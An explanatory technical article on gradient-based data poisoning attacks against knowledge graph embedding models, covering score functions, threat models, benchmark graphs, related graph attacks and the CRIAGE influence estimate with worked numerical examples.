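# Gradient-based attacks on knowledge graph embeddings and the step back to discrete triples

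## Knowledge graph embeddings and what an attacker can change

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples (s, r, o), each linking a subject entity s to an object entity o through a relation r, as in (Albert Einstein, profession, scientist). Well-known examples include Freebase, DBpedia, YAGO and WordNet, and search engines, recommender systems and question-answering systems draw on such graphs. A knowledge graph embedding (KGE) model assigns a vector to every entity and relation in the graph and uses those vectors to predict how plausible any triple is, including triples that are not in the graph. Gradient-based attacks on KGE models try to spoil such a prediction by tampering with the recorded facts. The attacker computes a gradient, the direction in which a small shift of the vectors changes the prediction fastest. But the attacker can move the vectors only by adding or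 deleting triples, and so has to find triples whose addition or deletion would shift the vectors in roughly that direction.

KGE models are used to fill gaps in knowledge graphs, a task called link prediction. According to figures cited in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017), more than 66% of the person entries in Freebase and DBpedia lack a birthplace. Given an incomplete triple such as (Marie Curie, born in, ?), the model scores every entity in the graph as a possible object and ranks the entities by score.

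A knowledge graph G is a subset of E × R × E, where E is the set of entities and R is the set of relations. Some papers write its triples as (h, r, t), for head, relation and tail. *LLMAtKGE* (2025), which uses large language models as attackers, keeps this definition and adds a textual description to each entity and relation.

### Score functions

To score a triple (s, r, o), a model looks up the vectors e_s, e_r and e_o and feeds them to a score function ψ, which returns a single number that is higher for more plausible triples. The learned vectors lie in a continuous space called the latent space. Four models appear often in the attack literature, and they differ mainly in ψ.

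DistMult, which goes back to *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014), is the simplest of the multiplicative ones. It multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

ψ(s, r, o) = Σ_i (e_s)_i (e_r)_i (e_o)_i

The target triple is the fact whose score or rank the attacker wants to change. If its vectors are e_s = (1, 1), e_r = (1, 0.5) and e_o = (1, 1), the first coordinates multiply to 1 and the second to 0.5, so the score is their sum, 1.5.

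Since multiplication ignores order, DistMult gives (s, r, o) and (o, r, s) the same score. That suits "is married to" and fails for "is the parent of"; *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) describes the assumption that all relations are symmetric as clearly unrealistic. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, tried DistMult on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation, and it predicted only the symmetric one correctly. Their own model, ComplEx, keeps the product but uses vectors of complex numbers and takes the complex conjugate of the object's vector:

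ψ(s, r, o) = Re( Σ_i (e_s)_i (e_r)_i conj((e_o)_i) )

The conjugate breaks the symmetry. For example, with one coordinate and e_s = 1, e_r = i, e_o = i, the triple (s, r, o) scores 1 and the reversed triple scores −1.

ConvE, from Dettmers and colleagues, replaces the fixed product of subject and relation with a small neural network. The network reshapes e_s and e_r into two-dimensional grids, stacks them, runs convolution filters over the stack, flattens the output and projects it to the length of an entity vector. The model uses the object only at the end, when it takes the dot product of this vector with e_o.

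All three models therefore fit one formula:

ψ(s, r, o) = z(s, r) · e_o

Here z(s, r), the subject-relation vector, depends only on the subject and the relation. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, write DistMult and ConvE in this form and base an attack on it. For DistMult, z(s, r) is the coordinate-wise product of e_s and e_r, and for ConvE it is the network's output. Multiplying out the ComplEx formula also gives a dot product of real vectors, in which z(s, r) lists the real parts of the product of e_s and e_r followed by the imaginary parts, and e_o lists its real and imaginary parts in the same order. In the small example, z(s, r) = (1, 0.5), and its dot product with (1, 1) is again 1.5.

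TransE is an additive model. It treats the relation as a translation that should carry the subject's vector to the object's, and scores a triple by how far the translation misses:

ψ(s, r, o) = −‖e_s + e_r − e_o‖

The best possible score is 0. No choice of z(s, r) turns this expression into a plain dot product with e_o, so a method that relies on the shared form does not apply to TransE without modification.

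### Training

A knowledge graph records only facts that are supposed to hold, and a model that saw nothing else could do well by scoring every triple highly. Training therefore needs negative samples, which the procedure makes by swapping the subject or object of a recorded triple for another entity and assuming that the result is false. Dettmers and colleagues go as far as this idea allows. For each pair (s, r) in the training graph their procedure scores all entities at once, with the label y = 1 for each entity o such that the graph contains (s, r, o), and y = 0 for every other entity. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns each score into a probability, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy, here up to a constant factor:

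L(G) = − Σ_(s,r) Σ_o [ y log σ(ψ(s, r, o)) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(ψ(s, r, o))) ]

In the small example, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the triple adds about 0.20 to the loss if the graph contains it and about 1.70 if it is a negative sample. Pezeshkpour and colleagues use the same loss. Their printed formula lacks the leading minus sign, but their derivatives match the formula with the sign included.

True facts missing from the graph also get the label y = 0, and a target triple is usually one of these. If its pair (s, r) occurs in the training graph, training under this scheme pushes its score down, so a model that still ranks it first does so because of other triples. The attacker can change those other triples. At the end of training, the vectors sit roughly where the gradients of all the loss terms cancel. An edit, meaning the addition or deletion of one triple, changes some of those terms and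 so shifts the point where they cancel.

Studies differ in the loss they use. The logistic loss of Trouillon and colleagues is the same function in another notation, plus a penalty on large vectors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) instead trained their models with a softmax cross-entropy, which divides a fixed total probability among the entities. A formula that an attacker derives from one loss may not hold for a victim model trained with the other.

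### Ranking

To test a model, researchers hold out some triples, hide one entity of each and check how highly the model ranks the correct entity. They score the original triple and every triple made by replacing the object o with another entity. The rank of o is 1 plus the number of replacements with a higher score. They then do the same for the subject. Filtered ranking excludes from the count any replacement that forms a triple already in the training, validation or test data, because a model should not be penalized for ranking another true answer first.

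Suppose the correct object scores 1.5 and its three closest rivals score 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9, so its rank is 2. If the graph already contains the triple with the top-scoring rival, the filter removes that rival and the rank becomes 1.

Two measures summarise the ranks. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1/rank over all test triples and both sides:

MRR = 1/(2|T|) · Σ_(x in T) [ 1/rank_s(x) + 1/rank_o(x) ]

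where T is the set of test triples. Hits@1 is the share of cases in which the correct entity comes first. MRR registers mostly what happens near the top of the list: a fall from rank 1 to rank 2 costs a case half a point, and a fall from 50 to 100 costs a hundredth.

Attackers usually try to change the target's score, but papers report ranks, and a change in score does not always change the rank. If the scores of the rivals above stayed fixed, a drop in the target's score from 1.5 to 1.3 would not change its rank, while a drop to 1.1 would move it down one place. Retraining also changes the rivals' scores. Ties are a smaller worry. The formula counts only rivals with strictly higher scores, so a model that gave many entities the same score would look better than it was. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) reports that ConvE's MRR on the benchmark graph WN18RR is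 0.444 whether the correct triple is placed first, last or at random among its ties.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

These attacks assume that the attacker can change only the training data and cannot edit the model's vectors directly. They are therefore data poisoning attacks, which alter the training data so that the resulting model makes errors at test time. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises the input. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) present *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* as the first study of poisoning for KGE models.

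Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, give an example of fraud detection on a graph of people and bank accounts. The model predicts the missing triple (Karl, affiliated with, Joe the mobster). The attacker adds triples that connect Karl to an unsuspicious person named Bob, and the retrained model no longer predicts the link to Joe. Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo (2024), in *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, point to other possible downstream harms, such as recommender systems that unfairly favour certain items and question-answering systems that return manipulated answers.

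The problem has two levels. On the outer level the attacker chooses an edit, which turns the graph G into G′. On the inner level training on G′ produces new vectors. Writing θ(G) for the vectors that training on G produces, the influence of the edit is the resulting change in the target triple's score:

influence = ψ(s, r, o; θ(G′)) − ψ(s, r, o; θ(G))

An attacker who wants the prediction to fail looks for the edit with the most negative influence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reverse the sign and maximise the drop in score. They also consider the opposite attack, which raises the score of a false triple. In the small example, suppose that retraining after some edit moves e_o from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.8) and leaves z(s, r) unchanged. The score falls from 1.5 to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the edit's influence is −0.3.

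An exact solution would require fully retraining the model for every triple the attacker considers adding or deleting. The usual benchmarks have millions of possible additions, so attackers estimate each triple's influence instead of measuring it.

Most of this research studies targeted attacks, which try to degrade or promote a specific fact. *RAG Safety* (2025) also mentions recent untargeted work that uses logic rules to choose triples whose manipulation damages the graph's meaning as a whole.

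### The usual threat model

The standard attacker knows the model's architecture and learned vectors (the white-box setting) but can change only the data. Papers differ in how many edits they allow and where.

In their instance-attribution study, Bhardwaj and colleagues allow one edit per target triple, which must involve the target's subject or object. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also make single edits but restrict them to triples of the form (s′, r′, o), which share the target's object. Zhang and colleagues give the attacker a budget of M edits per target. Their direct attacks edit triples that contain one of the target's entities, with a budget of one deletion or six additions on WN18, a WordNet graph, and four deletions or eight additions on FB15k, a Freebase graph. Their indirect attacks edit triples around a neighbouring entity, so that a check of the target's own triples would miss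 them. Indirect attacks need far larger budgets, up to 60 additions per target, because only a small part of the effect reaches the target.

The attacks in all three papers work mainly through the entities near the target, rather than through relation vectors. Zhang and colleagues argue that a relation takes part in so many facts that a few edits can hardly change its vector. Counts from FB15k-237, a later version of FB15k, support this, since a relation there occurs on average in about 1,150 training triples and an entity in about 37.

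It is much more realistic to assume that an attacker has access to the data than that they know all the learned vectors. Zhang and colleagues point out that Freebase accepted wiki contributions from its users, and anyone who can contribute to a graph can add a false triple. Results that assume full knowledge of the vectors describe a well-informed attacker and may have little bearing on an outsider who sees only the public graph.

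An attacker could try to push the correct object o down the list by adding the triple (s, r, o′) to raise the score of some rival o′. But under filtered ranking, o′ is dropped from the comparison once the graph contains that triple. Bhardwaj and colleagues rule out this move for that reason in their relation-patterns paper, and the attacker has to raise the rival's score less directly.

Researchers typically train a model on the original graph, let the attack choose its edits, apply them, train a new model with the same settings, and compare results on the target triples before and after. The choice of targets strongly affects the results. In the attribution study, Bhardwaj and colleagues select up to 100 test triples from those that the original model ranks first, so MRR starts at 1.00 and can only fall. Some of the fall may come from retraining alone, so random edits are a necessary baseline.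 Zhang and colleagues select 100 test triples at random, and their models start at an MRR between 0.19 and 0.44, so a given percentage drop does not mean the same thing in the two papers.

### The benchmark graphs

Most of the experiments use one or more of four graphs. WN18 and WN18RR come from WordNet, a lexical database, and mostly link broader terms to narrower ones. FB15k-237 comes from Freebase and has many facts about films, actors, awards and sports. YAGO3-10 covers YAGO entities with at least ten relations each, and most of its triples give people's attributes, such as citizenship or profession. The counts below come from *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020).

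| Graph | Entities | Relations | Training triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 40,943 | 18 | 141,442 |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 11 | 86,835 |
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 237 | 272,115 |
| YAGO3-10 | 123,182 | 37 | 1,079,040 |

Entity counts differ slightly between papers. Bhardwaj and colleagues, for instance, use 40,559 entities in WN18RR and 14,505 in FB15k-237, after removing validation and test triples that contain entities missing from the training data.

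WN18 is known to be flawed because many of its relations come in inverse pairs. The training data may contain (cat, hypernym, feline) while the test data contains (feline, hyponym, cat). Dettmers and colleagues report that 94% of triples have such a link to the test set. They wrote a simple rule-based model that only detects inverse relations, and it reached an MRR of 0.963 on WN18, above ConvE's 0.943. They then built WN18RR, which removes the inverse relations. The rule-based model still scores 0.35 on it because symmetric relations such as "similar to" were left in. On FB15k-237 and YAGO3-10, the same model scores about 0.01.

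If a prediction depends on one inverse triple, deleting that triple may be enough to ruin the prediction, so attack results on WN18 could make models look more fragile than they would be on a graph without inverse pairs. Zhang and colleagues used WN18, as did Pezeshkpour and colleagues. The two papers by Bhardwaj and colleagues used WN18RR and FB15k-237.

The datasets also differ in density. By the counts in the table, an average entity appears in about 4 training triples in WN18RR, 18 in YAGO3-10 and 37 in FB15k-237, so one edit is a far larger share of the evidence about an entity in WN18RR than in the other two.

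The models also differ in how well they perform before any attack. In the attribution study, DistMult had an MRR of 0.48 on WN18RR and 0.34 on FB15k-237, while TransE had an MRR of 0.21 on WN18RR and a Hits@1 of only 0.02. The benchmarks are also small compared with the graphs they stand in for. DBpedia has more than 4 million entities according to *Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Explainable AI* (2020), and YAGO3-10 has less than a thirtieth as many.

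## Why a gradient does not name a triple

Attacks on image classifiers show how an attacker can use a gradient when the input is continuous. An image is a list of pixel intensities, and the classifier computes a score for each class from them using fixed weights. The attacker computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the pixels, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and submits the altered image. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack of this kind, moves every pixel by the same small amount and uses only the sign of the gradient to choose between up and down. For example, if an image has two pixels, (0.60, 0.40), and the gradient is (2, −1), a step of 0.01 changes the image to (0.59, 0.41) and lowers the score by about 0.03.

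An attack on an image is complete once the pixels are altered, because the attacker directly controls the values with respect to which they took the gradient. Image files store intensities at discrete levels, usually 256, so the attacker has to round the altered values, but rounding shifts each pixel by at most half the gap between levels.

The input to a KGE model is a set of identifiers, which only select vectors. An attacker can easily differentiate ψ with respect to these vectors, but they are learned parameters, so they correspond to an image classifier's weights rather than its pixels.

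Differentiating with respect to the identifier does not help either. The subject can be written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of s and a 0 for every other entity. In DistMult, the derivative of the score with respect to the position of another entity s′ is exactly ψ(s′, r, o), the score of the triple with s′ as its subject, which the attacker could have computed without calculus. Swapping the subject also changes the question, since a birthplace prediction for another person is no longer a prediction about Marie Curie. Unlike an image, a triple of identifiers cannot be subtly altered, so the attacker has to attack the training data.

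### The perturbed vector belongs to no entity

The small DistMult example had e_s = (1, 1), e_r = (1, 0.5) and e_o = (1, 1), with a score of 1.5. The gradient of the score with respect to e_s is the coordinate-wise product of e_r and e_o, which is (1, 0.5). To lower the score, the attacker moves e_s against the gradient. A step of 0.5 gives

(1, 1) − 0.5 · (1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.75)

and a new score of 0.5 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.875. If e_s were an image, the attack would now be complete. But triples contain identifiers, not vectors, and the attacker cannot write (0.5, 0.75) into the model.

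A gradient step from one entity's vector will almost never land exactly on another's, because the entities are isolated points in a space with many dimensions. In their attribution study, Bhardwaj and colleagues used entity vectors with 200 coordinates in nearly all their models, so the 14,505 entities of FB15k-237 occupy only 14,505 points in a 200-dimensional space.

Rounding to the nearest entity does not produce an edit. Suppose the graph contains an entity a with the vector (0.4, 0.9), which is close to (0.5, 0.75). If s had that vector, the target's score would be 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85, so the attacker would like s to resemble a. Many edits might make s more like a, such as copying one of a's facts to s or deleting a fact that sets s apart from a. Even if an entity were exactly at (0.5, 0.75), the attacker would still need a relation and a second entity to form a new triple about s.

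The same difficulty arises when the attacker optimises the subject-relation vector z(s′, r′) of a triple to be added. FB15k-237 has about 3.4 million possible subject-relation pairs (14,505 × 237), each with its own z. The optimised vector generally matches none of them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues take this approach and need a separate network to turn the vector back into a pair.

### An edit acts only through retraining

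Suppose the attacker adds (s, r′, o′), where e_r′ = (0.5, 1) and e_o′ = (−1, 0.2). To raise the new triple's score, retraining pushes e_s in the direction of the product of e_r′ and e_o′, which is (−0.5, 0.2). The dot product of that push with the gradient (1, 0.5) is −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, so the push lowers the target's score, at least at first.

The attacker wanted to move e_s along (−1, −0.5), but it was pushed along (−0.5, 0.2), which has the wrong sign in the second coordinate. Each available pair (r′, o′) gives one direction, and the attacker has to choose among those directions.

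The new triple also pushes e_r′ along (−1, 0.2) and e_o′ along (0.5, 1). Both vectors take part in other facts, whose entities shift in turn. The facts already recorded about s pull e_s back towards its old position. The final position of e_s depends on all of these forces, and so does the target's score, which also depends on e_r and e_o. To keep the calculation manageable, Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume that adding a triple (s′, r′, o) moves only e_o and neglect the smaller shifts in e_s and e_r.

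Retraining can disturb predictions that have little to do with the edits, and a gradient computed at the old vectors contains no information about this disturbance. In one of the random baselines of their attribution study, Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted one triple per target from anywhere in the graph. On FB15k-237, DistMult's MRR on the targets fell from 1.00 to 0.68 after retraining. At most 100 of the 272,115 triples were deleted, so few of them can have involved the target entities. Some targets probably held first rank by a narrow margin and lost it when retraining changed the vectors slightly. On the sparser WN18RR, the same baseline lowered the MRR only to 0.97.

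### A gradient for every possible triple

The attacker could try to avoid the vectors and differentiate with respect to the graph. The training graph can be written as a three-dimensional array, often called an adjacency tensor, in which the entry for each possible triple is 1 if the graph contains that triple and 0 if it does not. These entries are the labels y in the training loss. The attacker would let each entry take any value between 0 and 1, compute the gradient of the target's score with respect to every entry, and flip the entry with the most promising derivative. Each coordinate of this gradient corresponds to one triple, so no decoding would be necessary.

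The array has |E|² · |R| entries. For FB15k-237, this is 14,505² × 237, or about 50 billion. Storing a four-byte number for each would take roughly 200 gigabytes, although the graph has only about one training triple for every 183,000 entries. The array would have about 18 billion entries for WN18RR and 560 billion for YAGO3-10. In both of their papers, Bhardwaj and colleagues say that attacks designed for simpler graphs do not scale to knowledge graphs because they need such dense gradients.

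If the attacker may edit only near the target, one entity is fixed and the number of possible additions falls sharply, to |E| · |R|. In their relation-patterns paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues put this number on the order of millions for FB15k-237, compared with at most thousands of possible deletions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give up to 4.5 million additions per target for YAGO3-10. A computer can easily hold a few million derivatives, so the size of the array is only part of the problem.

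What makes the derivatives expensive is that the labels do not appear in the score function. With the vectors held fixed, ψ(s, r, o) is the same number whatever else the graph contains, so its derivative with respect to every label is zero. The training loss does contain the labels, but its derivative is no more useful. Since log σ(x) − log(1 − σ(x)) = x, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the label of a candidate triple is

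∂L/∂y(s′, r′, o′) = −ψ(s′, r′, o′)

This is the candidate's own score with the sign reversed, so it does not depend on the target. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested how well a candidate's own score predicts its effect on the target. On two small graphs, Nations and Kinship, they made edits one at a time, retrained the model after each and recorded the exact change in the target's score. Ranking the candidates by their own scores gave correlations of between −0.09 and 0.03 with the ranking by measured change, no better than chance.

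A useful derivative therefore has to capture how changing one label changes the vectors learned in training, and how that in turn changes the target's score. Computing the first part requires the second derivatives of the training loss, which form a matrix called the Hessian, or an approximation that avoids them.

Rounding is also much cruder here than in an image. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but an entry of the array can change only from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If a small gradient step raises an entry from 0 to 0.03, rounding it down to 0 cancels the attack, and raising it to 1 makes the step more than thirty times as large as the attacker calculated. The predicted effect may not hold for a change that large.

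### Gradient attacks on single-relation graphs

On graphs with one kind of edge, such as citation networks, attackers can sometimes take the gradient of the graph directly. The usual victim is a graph convolutional network (GCN), which classifies nodes by combining the features of each node with those of its neighbours. With two layers its prediction is

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₁ ) · W₂ )

Here X holds the node features, W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and softmax turns the results into class probabilities. Â is a normalised version of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Because the graph appears in the formula for the prediction, an attacker can hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to each entry of the adjacency matrix.

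*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack called GradArgmax. The attack gives every pair of nodes a coefficient equal to the pair's entry in the adjacency matrix, and computes the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to each coefficient. A positive derivative indicates that adding the edge should increase the loss, and a negative one that deleting it should. The attack picks the pair whose derivative is largest in absolute value, adds or deletes the edge accordingly, and repeats until it reaches the limit on changes.

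In their node classification tests, Dai and colleagues let the attacker delete one edge within two steps of the target node. They also tried every permitted deletion, which shows the best result any attack could reach. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in each case. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks, and Finance is a network of buyers, sellers and credit cards.

| Graph | Nodes | Matrix entries | No attack | Random deletion | GradArgmax | Best possible deletion |
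|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7.3 million | 81.0% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 11 million | 71.6% | 67.6% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 389 million | 79.9% | 79.0% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| Finance | 2,382,980 | 5.7 trillion | 88.7% | 87.4% | 86.3% | 85.2% |

On the three citation networks, the gradient came within about half a percentage point of the best possible choice. So a gradient can work quite well on a discrete graph when each of its coordinates stands for an edge and the model stays fixed. The full matrix for Finance would have over a hundred times as many entries as the array for FB15k-237, but the attack needed only the few entries for existing edges near the target. Dai and colleagues note that their method must otherwise consider every pair of nodes, and then cannot scale to large graphs without further approximation.

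GradArgmax did badly in another of their experiments, in which the model had to predict how many separate pieces a graph had. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, with a model that passed information along four steps, the attack lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 95.8%. Random edits lowered it slightly more, to 95.1%, and a genetic algorithm that did not use the gradient lowered it to 65.3%. Dai and colleagues suspect the cause is the model's final step, which pools all the nodes into a single vector. The gradient then spreads over all the nodes, and most of its entries look alike.

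These experiments attack a model that has finished training. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the victim model is instead retrained on the altered graph, as in a KGE attack. Zügner et al. consider gradient methods unsuited to discrete data and do not differentiate with respect to the adjacency matrix. Their attack, Nettack, replaces the GCN with a simplified model without the ReLU, so the class scores reduce to Â²XW. For each permitted edge, it computes the simplified model's loss with that edge flipped, then keeps the best flip and repeats. The search is fast enough to be practical because a prediction depends only on nodes within two steps of the target, and because they derived a formula that updates each entry of Â² in constant time after a flip.

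Nettack does use gradients to choose changes to the node features, which, like the edges, are 0 or 1. The stand-in model's class scores are linear in the features, so for a fixed pair of classes the gradient gives the exact effect of switching a feature from 0 to 1. The scores depend on the edges through the square of a normalised matrix, so the gradient would only approximate the effect of changing an edge.

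In their attribution study, Bhardwaj and colleagues list Nettack among the attacks that cannot be applied to KGE models because they need gradients of a dense adjacency matrix. That explanation fits GradArgmax but not Nettack, which relies on quickly recomputing a prediction after an edge changes while the surrogate model's weights stay fixed. This does not carry over to a KGE model, because its prediction changes only when its vectors do.

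An attack can differentiate through retraining. *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), a survey, reports that Zügner and Günnemann did this in a later attack. Their attack treats the graph as a set of hyperparameters, or settings fixed before training, and uses approximate gradients of the trained model's performance with respect to them. Unlike the targeted attacks on KGE models, it aims to reduce the model's overall performance.

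Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) study the problem closest to the KGE one in *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction*. Their paper examines conditional network embedding, which learns a vector for each node of a single-relation graph and predicts links from the distances between vectors. As in a KGE model, an edge can influence a prediction only by changing the learned vectors. Chen and colleagues calculate the derivative of one link's predicted probability with respect to the presence of another in two parts: how the optimal vectors respond to the change, and how the probability responds to the vectors.

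They want to find the edges whose flipping would most disturb the predictions for the whole graph. They measure this disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence has its minimum at the unaltered graph, so its first derivative there is zero. They therefore use the second-order term, which they can compute from the squares of the derivatives of the link probabilities.

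The calculation requires inverting a Hessian that covers every coordinate of every node. For a graph of 1,000 nodes with vectors of 8 coordinates, this is an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix with 64 million entries, which an ordinary computer can invert. For the entity vectors of FB15k-237, at 200 coordinates each, the matrix would have about 2.9 million rows and over 8 trillion entries. Chen and colleagues also offer an estimate that takes less computation because it retrains only the vectors of the flipped edge's two nodes.

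Differentiating with respect to the graph is thus feasible in two cases. In the first, the graph appears in the prediction formula, as in a GCN, and either the graph is small or the permitted edits all lie near the target. In the second, the vectors depend on the graph through training, as in Chen and colleagues' model, and there are few enough nodes for the second derivatives to be manageable. The standard KGE benchmarks fit neither case without further approximations.

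### Adversarial training in latent space

Some work on KGE models uses optimised vectors directly, without turning them into triples, but its purpose is to improve the model. *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors* (Minervini, Demeester and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for making link predictions respect logical rules. For example, a model that gives high scores to (cat, is a, feline) and (feline, is a, animal) should also give a high score to (cat, is a, animal). The method, adversarial set regularisation, searches for vectors that make the model break such a rule as badly as possible. It measures the violation with an inconsistency loss, which is the score of the rule's conditions minus the score of its conclusion, or zero if the conclusion scores higher. If a rule has several conditions, the loss uses the lowest of their scores.

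A simpler rule is that relation b implies relation r. For example, the capital of a country is also located in it. Suppose DistMult has learned the vectors (1, 0.2) for b and (0.6, 0.5) for r, and entity vectors must have coordinates between 0 and 1. Subtracting r's vector from b's gives (0.4, −0.3), so the worst violation occurs when the subject and object vectors are both (1, 0). In that case, b scores 1, r scores 0.6 and the inconsistency loss is 0.4. Training then adjusts the relation vectors to reduce this loss while still fitting the recorded facts, and the search for violations starts again.

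Probably no entity in the graph has the vector (1, 0), but the search can still use it because the person training the model runs the search and feeds the vectors straight into the score function. A rule that holds for the worst possible vectors also holds for every real entity. Searching over vectors also replaces a search over combinations of entities with a continuous problem, which for some rules has an exact solution like the one above. Minervini and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that checked rules on randomly chosen entities, many of which already satisfied the rule and so contributed little to training.

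The method raised ComplEx's MRR from 0.641 to 0.698 on FB122, a Freebase graph with 9,738 entities. Most of the gain came from test facts that could be deduced from the rules, where MRR rose from 0.887 to 0.984. On the remaining facts it rose only from 0.329 to 0.338. On WN18, with only a fifth of the training data, MRR rose from 0.356 to 0.366.

A poisoning attacker could run the same kind of search and find vectors on which the model fails, but could not use them, because the attacker cannot feed a vector into the score function and the search does not indicate which fact to add or delete. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out in the attribution study that the adversarial samples in this line of work lie outside the input domain, which consists of triples.

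### What the gradient still provides

The gradient on its own fails to identify an edit, but it does contain information about which edits would work. If retraining moves the target's three vectors by small amounts Δe_s, Δe_r and Δe_o, the score changes by approximately

Δψ ≈ g_s · Δe_s + g_r · Δe_r + g_o · Δe_o

where g_s, g_r and g_o are the gradients of the score with respect to the three vectors. In the running example g_s = (1, 0.5). Suppose one edit would move e_s by (−0.2, 0.1) and another would move it by (0.1, −0.2), with the other two vectors unchanged. Both edits move e_s equally far, but the first lowers the score by 0.15 and the second leaves it at 1.5. The gradient distinguishes a harmful movement from a harmless one.

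The estimate is less accurate when several vectors move together. If e_s and e_o both move by (−0.2, 0.1), the formula predicts a drop of 0.30, but the true drop is 0.255. For small movements, an error of this size would rarely change which of two edits looks better.

The attacker still does not know the displacement that each candidate triple would cause. They can avoid retraining for every candidate by estimating the displacement from the loss, by comparing how candidate triples score before and after a gradient step on one of the target's vectors, or by optimising z(s′, r′) and decoding the result with an inverter network.

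## Estimating what one edit does without retraining

One training run on FB15k-237 takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics card, according to *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback* (2020). At that rate, an attacker would need about 98 years to retrain the model for each of the 3.4 million possible additions that share one target's object. Retraining it for each possible deletion among an average entity's 37 triples would take about nine hours.

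Pezeshkpour and colleagues use a formula instead of retraining the model. Their method, CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits), estimates how far one edit moves the vector of the target's object and converts that movement into a change in score.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose the target is (s, r, o) and the attacker adds (s′, r′, o). Write z for z(s, r), z′ for z(s′, r′), and φ = σ(z′ · e_o) for the probability that the model gave the added triple before the attack. CRIAGE assumes that only e_o moves, so the target's score changes by

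Δψ = z · Δe_o

and the attacker needs only Δe_o. The new triple adds one term to the training loss, −log σ(z′ · e_o). The gradient of this term with respect to e_o is −(1 − φ)z′, and its second derivative is the matrix φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ, which has d rows and d columns if the vectors have d coordinates.

When the original training ends, the gradient of the old loss with respect to e_o is zero. When retraining ends, the gradient of the new loss must be zero as well. Expanding the second condition to first order around the old e_o gives

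0 ≈ −(1 − φ)z′ + (H_o + φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ) Δe_o

Here H_o is the Hessian of the original loss with respect to e_o alone. The first term is the push from the new triple, and the second is the counterforce that builds up as e_o moves away from the position that suited the old facts. Solving for Δe_o and multiplying by z gives CRIAGE's estimate:

Δψ ≈ (1 − φ) zᵀ (H_o + φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′

The matrix in brackets is H_o plus a multiple of the outer product of z′ with itself. The Sherman–Morrison identity covers this case: (A + c·uuᵀ)⁻¹u = A⁻¹u / (1 + c·uᵀA⁻¹u). With it, the estimate becomes

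Δψ ≈ (1 − φ) zᵀH_o⁻¹z′ / (1 + φ(1 − φ) z′ᵀH_o⁻¹z′)

In this form the attacker inverts H_o once per target, and each further candidate takes only a few multiplications.

In the running example, z = (1, 0.5), e_o = (1, 1) and the target scores 1.5. Let H_o be the identity matrix and let the added triple have z′ = (−1, 0). The added triple scores −1, so φ is about 0.27. The numerator is 0.73 · (−1) and the denominator is 1 + 0.20 · 1, so the target's score falls by about 0.61, to 0.89. The object's vector moves from (1, 1) to (0.39, 1). If the old loss is exactly quadratic in e_o, solving the retraining problem numerically gives a drop of 0.60, so the first-order expansion is off by only about 0.01 here.

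### What makes an edit strong

If H_o is positive definite, meaning the loss curves upwards in every direction, the denominator is at least 1 and the sign of the estimate depends on zᵀH_o⁻¹z′. When H_o is the identity, this is the dot product of z and z′, so the attacker wants a z′ that points away from z.

The attacker also wants to add a triple to which the model assigns a low probability. If the model already gave the added triple a probability of 0.95, the factor 1 − φ would be 0.05 instead of 0.73, and retraining would barely move e_o. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the same effect for logistic regression, where training points with a high loss have more influence.

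The role of H_o is easiest to see with all the other vectors fixed. In a multiplicative model, the score of any triple with object o is then linear in e_o, so fitting e_o to those triples is itself a logistic regression. Leaving aside any penalty on large vectors, and the triples in which o is the subject, its Hessian is

H_o = Σ p(1 − p) z″z″ᵀ

where the sum runs over the subject-relation pairs that training scores against o, z″ is the vector of each pair, and p is the model's probability for the resulting triple. Directions in which many facts constrain e_o have high curvature. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

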